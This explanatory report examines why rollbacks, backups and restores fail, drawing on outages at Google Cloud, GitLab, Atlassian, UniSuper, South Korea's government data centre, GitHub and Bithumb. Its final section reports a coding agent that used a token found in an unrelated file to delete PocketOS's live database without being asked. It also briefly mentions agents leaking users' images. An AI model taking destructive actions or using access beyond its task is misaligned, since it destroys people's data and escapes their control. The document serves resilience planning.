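A fault in Service Control, a program that checks customers' requests against quotas and other policies, disrupted Google Cloud worldwide on 12 June 2025. According to Google's account, quoted in Willison (2025), the company had released a new version of the program region by region, but the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered the system, which copied it to every region within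 seconds. The program crashed everywhere, restarted and crashed again.

According to Google's report, as reposted by the booking software company Ventrata, the engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes, they had finished distributing an emergency switch that turned off the faulty part. The switch had the same purpose as a rollback, but it left the new version in place.

Smaller regions then began to recover. In us-central1, one of the largest, many copies of Service Control restarted at the same time and overloaded the database they all queried. Cyber Security News reports that Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff, a standard precaution in which each copy waits a random time before retrying and waits longer after every failure. Without it, copies that fail together tend to retry together, and the overload continues.

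Google had to slow the restarts and move some of the load to other databases. BTW Media's *One policy every region* puts the disruption in us-central1 at up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The emergency switch was fully in place after 40 minutes. A real rollback would probably have run into the same problem, because it would also have required restarting the program in every region.

Recovery time therefore includes more than the time needed to reverse a change. Google's preliminary timeline, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), shows that even the other regions did not recover fully until 12:48 p.m., about two hours after the outage began.

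### Rollbacks that leave no postmortem

The failures at Knight, CrowdStrike and Google Cloud are well known because they were so large. They reveal little about how often rollback fails in ordinary use, and there is good evidence that companies handle most bad releases without an outage.

The best evidence comes from *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which describes a system that monitors new releases at Azure. Azure's engineers started more than 300 deployments a day. They rolled out each one in stages, first to a small test group, then to lightly used regions, then to busy ones. Gandalf looked for failures that coincided with a deployment and sent the deployment system a signal to stop any release that seemed to be causing serious ones.

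Over eight months of monitoring the software that runs alongside customers' virtual machines, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures early. No bad release of this software caused a high-impact outage during that time. In more than 1,200 regional deployments of the services that manage the cloud itself, Gandalf missed two problems and raised two false alarms.

Stopping a release is easier than rolling it back, which also requires restoring the old version on machines that have already received the faulty one. Li and colleagues don't report how often restoring the old version worked. Presumably it worked most of the time, or the staged release had reached so few machines that a failed rollback didn't matter much.

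The published shares depend strongly on leaving out incidents that never became severe. If engineers successfully rolled back all 155 bad releases, counting those releases with the 152 Teams incidents would raise the share that rollback ended from 22% to about 62%. This figure only illustrates the effect of the omission and is not an estimate, because the two sets come from different services and years.

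Staged release cannot catch a fault that appears only after the last stage. Li and colleagues found that most catastrophic problems at Azure appeared within an hour of a deployment, but they describe one that Gandalf detected more than 32 hours later. At Google and Knight, the early stages ran the new software without the input that later caused the failure. Google's faulty version of Service Control reached every region without trouble because no policy change activated the fault. Knight installed its new code in stages over several days, but the flagged orders did not arrive until 1 August.

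A rollback can also be unavailable when someone needs it. Adobe's *AEM production code rollback procedures for Cloud Manager deployments* says that the built-in rollback in its website management product covers only certain deployments. Older deployments and those that change only the visible part of a site need another method. CircleCI (2026), which sells release tools, describes engineers who mostly avoided rollback and wrote a new change instead. Their older rollback tools needed constant maintenance, and outdated scripts sometimes failed during incidents. CircleCI has an interest in making older tools look bad, but Mace, writing for Google, also says that the people running far too many services discover during an outage that their rollback is unsafe.

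Rehearsing rollbacks makes both problems easier to find. GitLab's release team, for example, did this every week on a test system. The shop's owner could install the new checkout program on a spare copy of the shop, place a test order, roll back and check that the old program can still read the order. The test order is needed because without it, the old program would have no new data to misread.

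## Why can several backups fail at the same time?

If backups fail independently, a shop that keeps a replica, a daily snapshot and the midnight copy should survive the failure of any one of them, and probably of any two. But several can fail at the same time. On the night of 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab deleted its main database by mistake, and the company found that most of its ways of getting the data back had already failed.

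### GitLab's outage

GitLab.com hosts software projects and their comments and task lists. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes a primary database server, which did all the work, and a secondary, a replica kept ready to take over.

At about 7 p.m. UTC the load on the database began to rise, partly because of spam and partly because a background job was deleting the account of a GitLab employee whom a troll had reported for abuse. By 11 p.m. the secondary had fallen so far behind that the primary had already discarded records of changes the secondary still needed, so it could not catch up. Engineers had to rebuild it by emptying its data directory and copying everything from the primary again. One of them emptied the directory, but the copying program then seemed to hang, with no error message. It was waiting for the primary to respond, which is normal, but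 GitLab's instructions didn't mention this.

At about 11:30 p.m. an engineer suspected that leftover files were blocking the copy and began emptying the directory again, this time on the primary. The engineer noticed the mistake within a second or two and stopped the command, but GitLab (2017) estimated the next day that only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained.

GitLab had four procedures that might have supplied a copy of the data. The replica would have been the quickest, but it was empty, and the engineers knew this because they were repairing it. The two losses were connected, because a surge in load broke the replica and the repair led to the command that emptied the primary. GitLab was therefore most likely to delete the primary when it had no replica.

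GitLab's standard backup was supposed to be a daily job that exported the database with a program called pg_dump and uploaded the result to Amazon's storage service. When the engineers looked there, they found nothing. The database ran on PostgreSQL 9.6, but the job used pg_dump 9.2, which stopped with an error. GitLab's installation package chose which version of pg_dump to use by looking for a database directory on the same machine. The job ran on an application server that had no such directory, so the package fell back on the older version.

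The job sent an email each time it failed, but the receiving mail server rejected these messages because they didn't meet DMARC, a standard for detecting forged email. The same fault affected error messages from scheduled jobs in general, so another scheduled backup could also have failed unnoticed. GitLab's system automatically removed old dumps, which may be how the last good one disappeared.

GitLab rented its servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which can take snapshots of whole disks. The company had turned snapshots on for its file servers but not for its database servers, because it assumed its other procedures were sufficient. It also knew snapshots could be slow to restore, and one restore had taken more than a week. The lack of database snapshots produced no error for anyone to notice, as happens when a machine is missing from a backup schedule.

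The fourth procedure worked. Once a day, a job took a snapshot of the disk volume that held the live database and loaded it into staging, GitLab's internal test version of the site. GitLab had set this up to give its developers realistic test data, not for recovery. The latest automatic snapshot was almost 24 hours old, but at 5:20 p.m. that day, an engineer testing ways to reduce the load on the database had taken another by hand to get fresher data.

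According to the postmortem, nobody had tested the standard backup regularly because nobody was responsible for it. A single trial restore would have shown that the storage was empty.

### What the snapshot saved

The engineers copied the database back from staging. This took about 18 hours because staging used cheap, slow disks. GitLab.com came back online at around 6 p.m. on 1 February. The copy lacked webhooks, the settings that notify other programs of events, because the staging job removes them to prevent test data from triggering real messages. The engineers had to recover the webhooks separately from the original snapshot.

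GitLab lost the database changes made between 5:20 p.m. and midnight (or 11:30 p.m., according to another passage in the postmortem). It estimated the loss at roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code survived because GitLab kept it on other servers.

GitLab had a six-hour-old backup to restore from, though the popular version of this story is that all five of its backups failed. That version comes from the company's first post, where GitLab wrote that of five backup and replication techniques, "none are working reliably or set up in the first place". The next sentence of the post mentions that the six-hour-old backup was being restored. The count of five is also doubtful, because the post lists the regular backups and the uploads to Amazon separately, while the postmortem describes them as one procedure.

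InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) points out that the snapshot taken at 5:20 p.m. existed by chance. Without it, GitLab would have had to restore from the automatic snapshot and would have lost almost a day of data instead of about six hours. GitLab had no recent copy that anyone had planned to use for recovery.

### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose a company has five recovery mechanisms, and each has a 10% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000.

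Now suppose that a tenth of each mechanism's failures come from one cause that disables all five, such as a fire or a stolen password. Each mechanism still fails 10% of the time, so testing them one by one would not reveal the difference. But the shared cause occurs 1% of the time (a tenth of 10%), so the chance that all five fail is about 1 in 100, a thousand times higher than before. Separate failures that happen to coincide add less than 1 in 100,000.

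This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. The same calculation shows which improvements help:

| Mechanisms, each failing 10% of the time | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Two, fully independent | 1 in 100 |
| Five, fully independent | 1 in 100,000 |
| Five, with a tenth of failures shared | About 1 in 100 |
| Ten, with a tenth of failures shared | About 1 in 100 |
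| Five, with a hundredth of failures shared | About 1 in 1,000 |

If a tenth of failures come from a shared cause, five mechanisms are no better than two independent ones, and adding five more of the same kind changes almost nothing. Only reducing the proportion of failures with a shared cause helps much. The tenth is an assumption, and famous outages can't provide a better figure because many of them became famous because they had a shared cause.

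GitLab's case doesn't fit the model perfectly, since no single fault disabled all the backups. The dump failed because of a version mismatch, and the disk snapshots had never been turned on. But they had been left off because staff believed the standard backup worked, and no one was responsible for testing it. Having several backups can make each one seem less important.

During the clean-up, GitLab also discovered that a problem with its secondary servers would stop its dumps. It now ran the dumps on a secondary to reduce the load on the primary, and it had suspended them while it rebuilt its secondaries. As a result, its newest dump was three days old when it published the postmortem on 10 February.

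### Atlassian: good backups and a slow restore

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, had much better backups than GitLab. Atlassian (2022) says it kept copies that could not be altered for 30 days and tested them continuously. After a mistaken deletion in April 2022, some customers still waited up to 14 days to get their data back.

The engineers wanted to remove an outdated app from customers' sites. The team that requested the deletion supplied identifiers for entire sites instead of for the app, and the deletion tool accepted either kind without a warning. Reviewers checked which command the script used but not the identifiers. Tests in staging couldn't reveal the error because the identifiers didn't exist there. A first live run on 30 sites succeeded because it used a correct list made before the mix-up.

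On 5 April the script deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes. Atlassian's monitoring detected nothing because the script followed a standard deletion procedure. A customer reported a problem eight minutes after the script started, but Atlassian didn't begin its major-incident process until 16 minutes after the script had finished.

Atlassian could restore a single customer's data, or all customers' data into a new environment, but it had no automated way to restore hundreds of selected customers into databases that others were still using. Returning those databases to an earlier point would have erased the other customers' recent work, as in the airline example, so engineers had to extract each affected customer's data from the backups and put it back piece by piece.

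Their original method created a new site for each deleted one and took about 70 steps, many of which replaced old identifiers with new ones. A batch of sites took about 48 hours, and the whole job would have taken three weeks. On 9 April they proposed reusing the old identifiers, which removed more than half the steps and cut the time to about 12 hours per site. They restored 771 of the 883 sites this way and finished on 18 April. No customer permanently lost more than five minutes of data.

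The script had also deleted site addresses and administrators' contact details. Most of the affected customers couldn't use the normal support form because it required a valid site address. Atlassian had to rebuild its contact list from billing records and old support tickets.

All of these customers had a sound backup, but they depended on the same restore procedure, which Atlassian had built for accidents affecting one or a few customers. Atlassian's earlier restores were therefore good evidence only about small accidents. The shop's owner faces a similar problem. A restore that takes four hours in a drill on a quiet day may take much longer when the provider is restoring hundreds of other customers at the same time.

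Atlassian responded by introducing a grace period for deletions and planning drills that restore many sites at once. In a November update, Atlassian (2022) said it had also reduced the number of services that can delete anything.

### UniSuper: one expiry date for both copies

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, ran many of its systems in a private cloud that Google operated. In May 2024 Google's system deleted that cloud. UniSuper's online services were unavailable for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*.

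A joint statement of 8 May, published by UniSuper (2024), said the fund had kept duplicates in two geographies and that the deletion affected both. It added that backups with another provider had minimised data loss. Many people concluded that the deletion had crossed regions and that only copies outside Google had survived.

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), published later that month, corrects this. The deletion affected one private cloud, spread across two zones of a single region. UniSuper's other private clouds survived, as did its backups in Google's ordinary storage service, which were in the same region as the deleted systems. Google says these backups, together with third-party backup software, were instrumental in the restoration. UniSuper's page now refers readers to this account.

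Google's staff had accidentally scheduled the deletion more than a year earlier. When they set up the private cloud in early 2023, they left one field blank, so the system filled in a one-year term and deleted the cloud when the term ended. UniSuper received no warning because Google sends one only when the customer requests the deletion.

Using two zones protects against a power failure in one, but the expiry date applied to both. The backups in the storage service were no farther away, but they survived because the expiry date didn't apply to them. In this case, the distance between the copies mattered less than whether one event could delete them all.

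### South Korea: the backup in the same room

Distance mattered in Daejeon, where South Korea's National Information Resources Service runs a data centre for the government. On 26 September 2025, contractors were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a server room to reduce the risk of fire when one of them caught fire. As at GitLab, the accident happened during work on a safeguard. The government's AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) reports in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026) that all 709 systems at the centre stopped and that restoring the last of them took 95 days.

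South Korea's audit board found that 237 of the 709 systems had kept their original data and backups in the same server room, and that the fire destroyed both, according to the newspaper article *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공* (김, 2026). The article adds that the centre had not backed up two collections of data at all because they were large and unstructured, and these are permanently lost.

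One of them was G-Drive, where civil servants kept their working files. It held 858 terabytes and had about 125,000 actual users, according to Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. An official believed that final reports had survived because a separate system for approving documents also stored them. If so, they survived in a system that, like GitLab's staging copy, was not mainly meant as a backup.

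The centre said that it backed up more than 60% of its main systems' data every day and made remote copies at another centre in Gongju. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that these remote copies covered only 352 of the 647 systems it counted at the time. None of the 96 systems destroyed in the burnt-out room had a standby server elsewhere.

The audit board found that 54 systems had disaster-recovery systems, but only seven of these played a part in the actual recovery. The centre had set no target times or priorities for recovery. It concentrated on the most badly damaged rooms, and 12 of the 58 most important systems took more than three weeks to restore, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026). The board put the total damage, including social costs, at 351.1 billion won. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center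 fire* (2026) reports that the centre had estimated 59.7 billion.

*공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄* (최, 2026) reports that the government now plans to make its most important systems recoverable within an hour and to close the Daejeon centre. The AI strategy committee's roadmap for the wider programme runs to 2030 and lists 8,207 public systems, about half of the total, that still need a recovery system or an off-site backup.

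### What makes copies independent

A backup protects against a shared cause of failure only if that cause can't reach it. For the shop, this means keeping at least one copy that doesn't share the live database's location, credentials, software or deletion path.

Keeping a backup in a separate location protects it against fire, flood and power failure at the main site, but can make recovery slower. South Korea's interior ministry told the AI strategy committee that recovery time can approach zero if the recovery centre is within 50 kilometres of the main one, but that a large disaster might then affect both. The shop can keep a snapshot nearby for everyday mistakes and a copy that is slower to restore far away, in case a rare event destroys the snapshot.

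Separate credentials protect against a stolen password, a malicious employee and an agent that misunderstands its task. Australia's financial regulator, APRA, told banks, insurers and pension funds in its letter *Security and adequacy of backups* (2024) that no single account or person should be able to modify or delete both the live data and the backup. iTnews' *APRA presses banks, funds to check backup storage and deletion controls* describes the letter as an apparent response to the UniSuper incident, although credentials were not the problem there. The rule fits AI agents better, because an agent whose credentials cover both the database and its backups can delete both within seconds. On the hosting platform Railway, an agent's deletion removed backups.

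Separate software prevents one bug from spoiling every copy. GitLab's volume snapshots didn't use pg_dump, so the wrong version of pg_dump couldn't harm them. But a second backup program needs updates, monitoring and someone who understands it. If nobody has time for this, the second program may fail so often that it adds little. Separate software is probably the least urgent of the four for a small business, provided that the owner tests the existing program.

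The deletion path is everything that can remove a copy, including commands, clean-up schedules, expiry dates and account closure. It is easy to miss because it often has nothing to do with the backup program. The shop's database, snapshot and midnight copy could all disappear together, even with three different passwords, if the owner's credit card expires and the provider closes the account. A copy with another company, paid for separately, would survive. So would a copy that the provider must keep for a fixed period whatever happens to the account, if the provider offers and honours this.

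A single copy that meets all four conditions protects data better than many that don't. If the shop's existing copies have a 1 in 100 chance of failing together, adding an independent copy that fails 10% of the time reduces the chance of losing everything to about 1 in 1,000. This is true even if the independent copy is slow and a day old.

The shop's owner can check much of this with a drill that treats the main account as lost, restoring the outside copy on a borrowed computer without logging in to the usual cloud account or using any password stored there. South Korea's state nuclear power company goes further and tests its recovery centre by cutting the power to its headquarters without notice. The shop's owner could also put a dummy file beside the outside copy and try to delete it with the agent's key. If the file disappears, the copy isn't independent of the agent.

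## What can be lost even when a restore succeeds?

Suppose the shop's owner has a good copy of the database and the restore works at the first attempt. The database then looks exactly as it did at an earlier moment. But the restore also removes any work people recorded there after the mistake, and it doesn't undo the mistake's effects outside the database. A fully successful restore can therefore make the harm harder to repair.

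### Undoing an edit after someone else has worked

Waghmare and Sufi tested what undo does to later work. In their file test, scripts played the part of an agent editing a file and, in some cases, a colleague editing it afterward. The researchers tried three ways to undo the agent's edit. The first restored a saved copy of the whole file, and the second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the versions from just before and after the agent's edit with the current file to remove the agent's change and leave the rest.

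| Colleague's later edit | Restore whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original file back | Original file back | Original file back |
| In another paragraph | Later edit erased | No undo, later edit kept | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| On the same line | Later edit erased | No undo, later edit kept | No undo, later edit kept |

Each result held for all four versions of the file, which differed only in their characters and line endings. Where the table shows no undo, the agent's mistake stayed in the file for a person to correct.

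Restoring a whole file erases any changes made after the copy was taken. A restore drill that only compares the restored file with the original would still count the restore as a perfect success.

This also happened in SQLite when the agent's tool created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table. The database matched its original state, but the new row was gone. A more careful method restored a value only if it was still the one the agent had written. It undid the agent's change without losing a later edit to a different row. If someone had edited the same row, it kept the newer value.

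Waghmare and Sufi also tested Git, which software developers use to record versions of their files, called commits. The documented way to undo a commit worked in ordinary cases but failed when the commit had completed a merge, which combines two lines of work. It restored the files but not the markers Git uses to track a merge in progress. A developer who then carried on would probably record the combined work as an ordinary change, with no link to the second line of work. In another case, a colleague had added a commit after the agent's. Undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on the disk.

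The last experiment tested whether an unsent draft survives closing and reopening a browser tab. A draft in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. The Safari test used a different method, which may explain part of the difference. A draft in an editor with formatting didn't come back in any of the three browsers. If the page saved every change to the browser's own storage, the plain-text draft came back in all three. Deciding whether an agent may close a tab therefore requires knowing which browser and which page are involved.

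These tests are small, and they come from the people who designed the classification scheme they support. The designers chose cases to probe particular claims, used made-up text, and never had two people write at the same time, so the results can't be turned into a failure rate. The file test shows that restoring a whole file erases later work, but not how often there is later work to erase, which depends mostly on how long a mistake goes unnoticed.

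### A bad edit at 10:00, discovered at 15:00

Suppose the shop sells 400 products and the owner asks an agent to halve the prices of 50 discontinued ones. At 10:00 the agent halves all 400 prices, so 350 are wrong. Nobody notices until 15:00. By then customers have placed 100 orders, 60 of which include a wrongly priced product. Staff have also changed eight of the wrong prices. For five they entered a new price from the supplier, and for the other three they took 10% off the halved price on the screen. The owner has a snapshot from just before 10:00 and can repair the damage in three ways.

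One option is to restore the snapshot, which corrects the 350 prices but erases the 100 orders and the eight price changes. The customers still have their confirmation emails, and the payment company has charged their cards, so the shop owes goods to 100 people it has no record of. If the restore takes four hours, the shop also misses another 80 orders.

The owner could instead restore only the old prices from the snapshot, and only where the current price is still the one the agent set, as in the SQLite test. This corrects 342 prices within minutes and keeps every order, though that includes the 60 cheap ones. A person has to check the remaining eight prices, of which five are right and three are too low.

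The third repair is to replay the day's work on a corrected system. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes a system built to do this for an email server. It records every user request as it arrives. After a mistake, the operator returns the whole server to an earlier moment (rewind), fixes the fault (repair), and has the system carry out the recorded requests again (replay). Because the system records what users asked for rather than the results they got, the replay can correctly process what the server got wrong the first time. For the shop, a replay would take 10% off the right price for those three products, but it would also put the 60 orders through at full price, which their customers never agreed to pay.

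| Repair | 350 wrong prices | Staff's eight price changes | 100 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the snapshot | All corrected | Lost | Lost |
| Put back unchanged prices only | 342 corrected | Kept, but three are too low | Kept, 60 of them too cheap |
| Rewind, repair and replay | All corrected | Kept and correct | Kept, but 60 at a price nobody accepted |

The second repair is the best one for this shop. It needs only a record of each product's old and new price, while replay needs software that was already recording requests before the mistake. Brown and Patterson's email version had about 25,000 lines of code. Replay may be worth building for a company that makes thousands of dependent changes an hour, because nobody could check all the leftovers by hand.

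Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a recovery test should separately measure whether the mistake is gone and whether legitimate later changes have survived. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) build a similar distinction into a control panel for agents. The user states which values the agent should change and which it must leave alone, and a separate checker uses fresh screenshots to check both. If a colleague edits the same document meanwhile, the system flags the conflict and leaves the choice to the user. In a study with 37 people, users felt more in control of recovery and trusted the agent more than they did with a chat interface. This is encouraging for the design, but the agent's results were the same with both interfaces, which shows that people's confidence in recovery can rise without any change in outcomes.

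When a system uses several databases, their backups must also date from the same moment. After a script deleted customer data in 2022, Atlassian aimed to restore everything to five minutes before the script ran. For 57 customers restored early on, engineers retrieved some backups by hand and returned some databases to an older point than the rest. The restores looked successful until a later audit revealed the mismatch, and Atlassian then recovered the missing data.

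### Downtime as the price of keeping later work

GitHub, which hosts software projects, had to choose between keeping its users' newest work and recovering faster. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), a network connection failed for 43 seconds, and an automatic tool switched from using databases on the US East Coast to accept changes to using others on the West Coast. Each side then held changes that the other lacked. By the time engineers worked this out, the West Coast databases had been accepting users' work for nearly 40 minutes.

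Switching straight back to the East Coast databases would have discarded that work. GitHub kept it, knowing that the site would be unusable for many people while engineers rebuilt the databases from backups. Service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

GitHub lost no user data in the end, but it had to deal with a few seconds of changes that had been saved only on the East Coast. One busy group of databases had 954 of them. Users had already repeated some of these changes, so adding them all back automatically could have duplicated them. GitHub also dropped about 200,000 notifications to other programs because they had been queued too long.

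GitHub's decision was probably right for a company whose customers trust it with work that nobody else can reconstruct. The shop might reasonably decide the other way. At 20 orders an hour, 40 minutes is about 13 orders, which the owner could rebuild from payment records and emails, while a day offline would mean losing 480. Neither choice recovers the hours already lost, and GitHub acknowledged that it could not undo the problems its outage had caused.

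### Effects that no copy can reach

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They found that this research concentrates more on gathering and retrieving that information than on governing or recovering it, and they call rollback the rarest capability. They treat external effects, such as a purchase, as separate from an agent's memory, but want each one to remain traceable to the record that authorised it. This helps someone find an effect but doesn't reverse it.

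Messages are a simple example because a person who has read one may already have acted on it. If a replay on Brown and Patterson's email server removes a message that a user had read before the repair, the system puts an explanatory note in the mailbox. If the user then deleted something because of that message, the deletion may no longer make sense, so the system cancels it, tells the user and leaves them to decide what they now want.

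Brown and Patterson also delayed one external effect, the final rejection of an incoming email. When their server rejected a message, it immediately notified the sender that delivery had failed but that it would keep trying, typically for four hours. An operator who corrected a wrong setting within that time could still deliver the message. After the final rejection, the system would not deliver it even if a replay showed that it should have, because the sender might have responded in some other way.

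Disclosure is harder to make up for. *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes a case in which no backup could help, because other people might also have copies of the images. Removing a leaked image stops new viewers but doesn't affect anyone who has already saved it. A leaked password is less serious if its owner replaces it quickly, since the old one then becomes useless, but somebody has to notice the leak first. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the incidents critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. An intruder could do a great deal with a working password in that time.

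Payments can be reversed only while the money is within reach. In February 2026, an employee of Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, entered bitcoin instead of won when paying out rewards from a promotion. *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (Lee, 2026) reports that the exchange credited about 620,000 bitcoins to 249 users. No AI agent was involved, but an agent could easily make the same mistake.

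Bithumb paid out bitcoins to users by mistake and recovered 99.7% of them the same day, asiae.co.kr's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* reports. It could do this because the coins were only entries in its own books, which showed far more bitcoins than it held. But some users had already sold 1,788 of the coins, worth about 160 billion won at the newspaper's valuation, and Bithumb had to replace those from its own assets.

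The sales also pushed down the price on the exchange, and correcting the balances could not reverse the decisions other customers made while trading at that distorted price. Bithumb paid affected users about 2.5 billion won. It also sued users who had sold the coins to get the money back, and by late August it had won two cases at first instance, according to 홍 (2026), in *빗썸 '비트코인 오지급' 1심 승소*. Bithumb recovered 99.7% of the coins, but the remaining 0.3% was still in the courts six months later.

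### When compensation is good enough

Compensation can replace undo when the harm is mainly financial and someone can cap it. Waghmare and Sufi warn that having a refund function doesn't prove that the cost is bounded. Someone also has to know what happened. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes the risk that a reset erases the agent's record of a payment, which would make that harder.

Waghmare and Sufi's definition of a compensable action has a gap, however, because it requires only the principal to accept the remaining difference. In the shop's case, the principal is the owner, and the customers don't have to agree.

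Suppose the shop would lose $20 of income on each of the 60 underpriced orders. The owner can honour the low prices and lose $1,200, or cancel the orders and refund everyone. Refunds cost the owner much less and return all the customers' money, but a customer who needed the product by Friday now has to find another one, perhaps at a higher price. The owner could call the mistake compensable under either remedy, but only honouring the prices leaves the customers no worse off. The owner should therefore count the full $1,200 as the cost of the mistake when deciding whether the agent may change prices without approval.

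Companies also decide which harms to count. Lee reports that South Korean exchanges use different criteria to classify incidents and decide on compensation. Gopax included errors that only prevented users from seeing what they owned. Bithumb classified an event as a system failure only if all users had trouble reaching core services for at least 10 minutes. If compensation follows that rule, a single customer who can't log in for a whole day gets none.

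## What happened when AI agents deleted live data?

The online shop is a made-up example, but agents have deleted real databases, and some of the owners have described how they tried to recover the data. The best-documented case involves PocketOS, a small company whose software helps rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, manage reservations, payments and vehicles.

### PocketOS

PocketOS kept its live database on Railway, a cloud hosting platform. An AI agent deleted the database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day.

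The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the company's staging environment, it found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. It needed a token for Railway's API to do this, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single request, and the volume, which held the live database, was gone nine seconds later.

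Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes. He complained that every Railway token was in effect a master key. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but conceded that this option wasn't obvious when creating a token. Crane also wanted to limit what a token could do within a project or environment, so that one for managing web addresses could never delete a volume.

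When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the live system used the same volume. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model composed it afterwards in answer to a question. However, the wrong guess it described is consistent with what happened.

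PocketOS had backups, but Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared along with the database. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old, and the shop would lose about 43,000 orders by going back to it.

On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company was still billing firms that had signed up within the past three months, although their accounts no longer existed in the restored database.

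Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps what it calls disaster backups at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, even for customers who haven't set up their own backups.

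Abdelwahab implies, but doesn't state, that the recovered data came from these disaster backups. Abdelwahab also writes that the deletion made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, so those may have survived too. If so, Crane was wrong to think they were gone, although Railway's documentation supported that belief.

Even so, the undo only partly worked. The old records came back too late for Saturday's customers, and PocketOS had meanwhile been running on the three-month-old copy. Somebody presumably had to combine Friday's database with the weekend's new bookings, much as GitHub had to reconcile two sets of changes in 2018.

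The delay also mattered because Crane didn't know whether the data would be recovered and had to decide whether to start rebuilding three months of bookings by hand. Most of that work would be wasted if the data was restored on Monday. A firm answer on Friday evening, even that the data was lost, would have helped a great deal.

### Four answers from one provider

In spring 2026, Railway customers could undo some deletions but not others, depending on how the data had been deleted and, apparently, on whom they asked.

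| What happened | Could the customer get the data back? |
|---|---|
| Someone deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard | Yes, for 48 hours |
| A customer deleted a volume through the API on 13 April | No, according to a Railway employee |
| PocketOS's agent deleted a volume through the API on 24 April | No answer for over 30 hours, then yes |
| A command inside the database deleted a customer's tables | Only from backups the customer had made |

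Railway designed the dashboard's grace period as a safeguard. Abdelwahab explains in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* that only an administrator could delete a volume through the dashboard. Railway then marked the volume for deletion, emailed the administrators and waited 48 hours for someone to cancel. The code in the article skips the wait if a request doesn't specify a delay. This may be how deletions through the API came to be immediate, since Railway had built the API for automated scripts that rely on commands running at once.

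The customer in the second row had two volumes attached at the same place, which stopped the database from starting, and deleted the wrong one through the API (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). When the customer asked whether any copy survived, a Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48 hours applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

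Eleven days later PocketOS's agent sent the same kind of request, and Railway recovered the data. If Railway was keeping disaster backups for everyone, it may well have had a copy of antjanlaban's volume too. The employee may have been describing what the API does without knowing about those backups. Or perhaps there was no usable copy, or Railway made a special effort for PocketOS because the case was drawing so much attention. The forum thread closed automatically a few weeks later, with no record of how the matter ended.

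The fourth customer, docrocket-mad, had read Abdelwahab's article on the PocketOS case and hoped for the same help. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer reported that someone had run a command that deletes a group of database tables and everything in them. The tables held the bookings, customer details and financial records of a business that teaches science to children. Another forum user, not labelled as Railway staff, replied that the disaster backups covered the loss of a volume, whereas this volume was intact and the data had been deleted by a valid command.

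That distinction is more about who is responsible than about what is possible. A copy of the volume made before the command would still contain the tables, unless Railway had already overwritten it with a newer one. But a customer can only count on what the provider will agree to restore. docrocket-mad accepted the explanation, started trying to reconstruct the data from the database's log of changes, and said Railway's article had arguably made its protection sound broader than it was.

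All four deletions would look the same to the shop's owner, because the orders would be missing. If the owner had tested undo by deleting a spare volume in the dashboard and restoring it, the test would have been valid for the dashboard but not for an agent that uses the API or types a command into the database. Agents often use those routes because they are quicker than clicking through a dashboard, so a test of undo should use the same route as the agent.

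### What Railway changed

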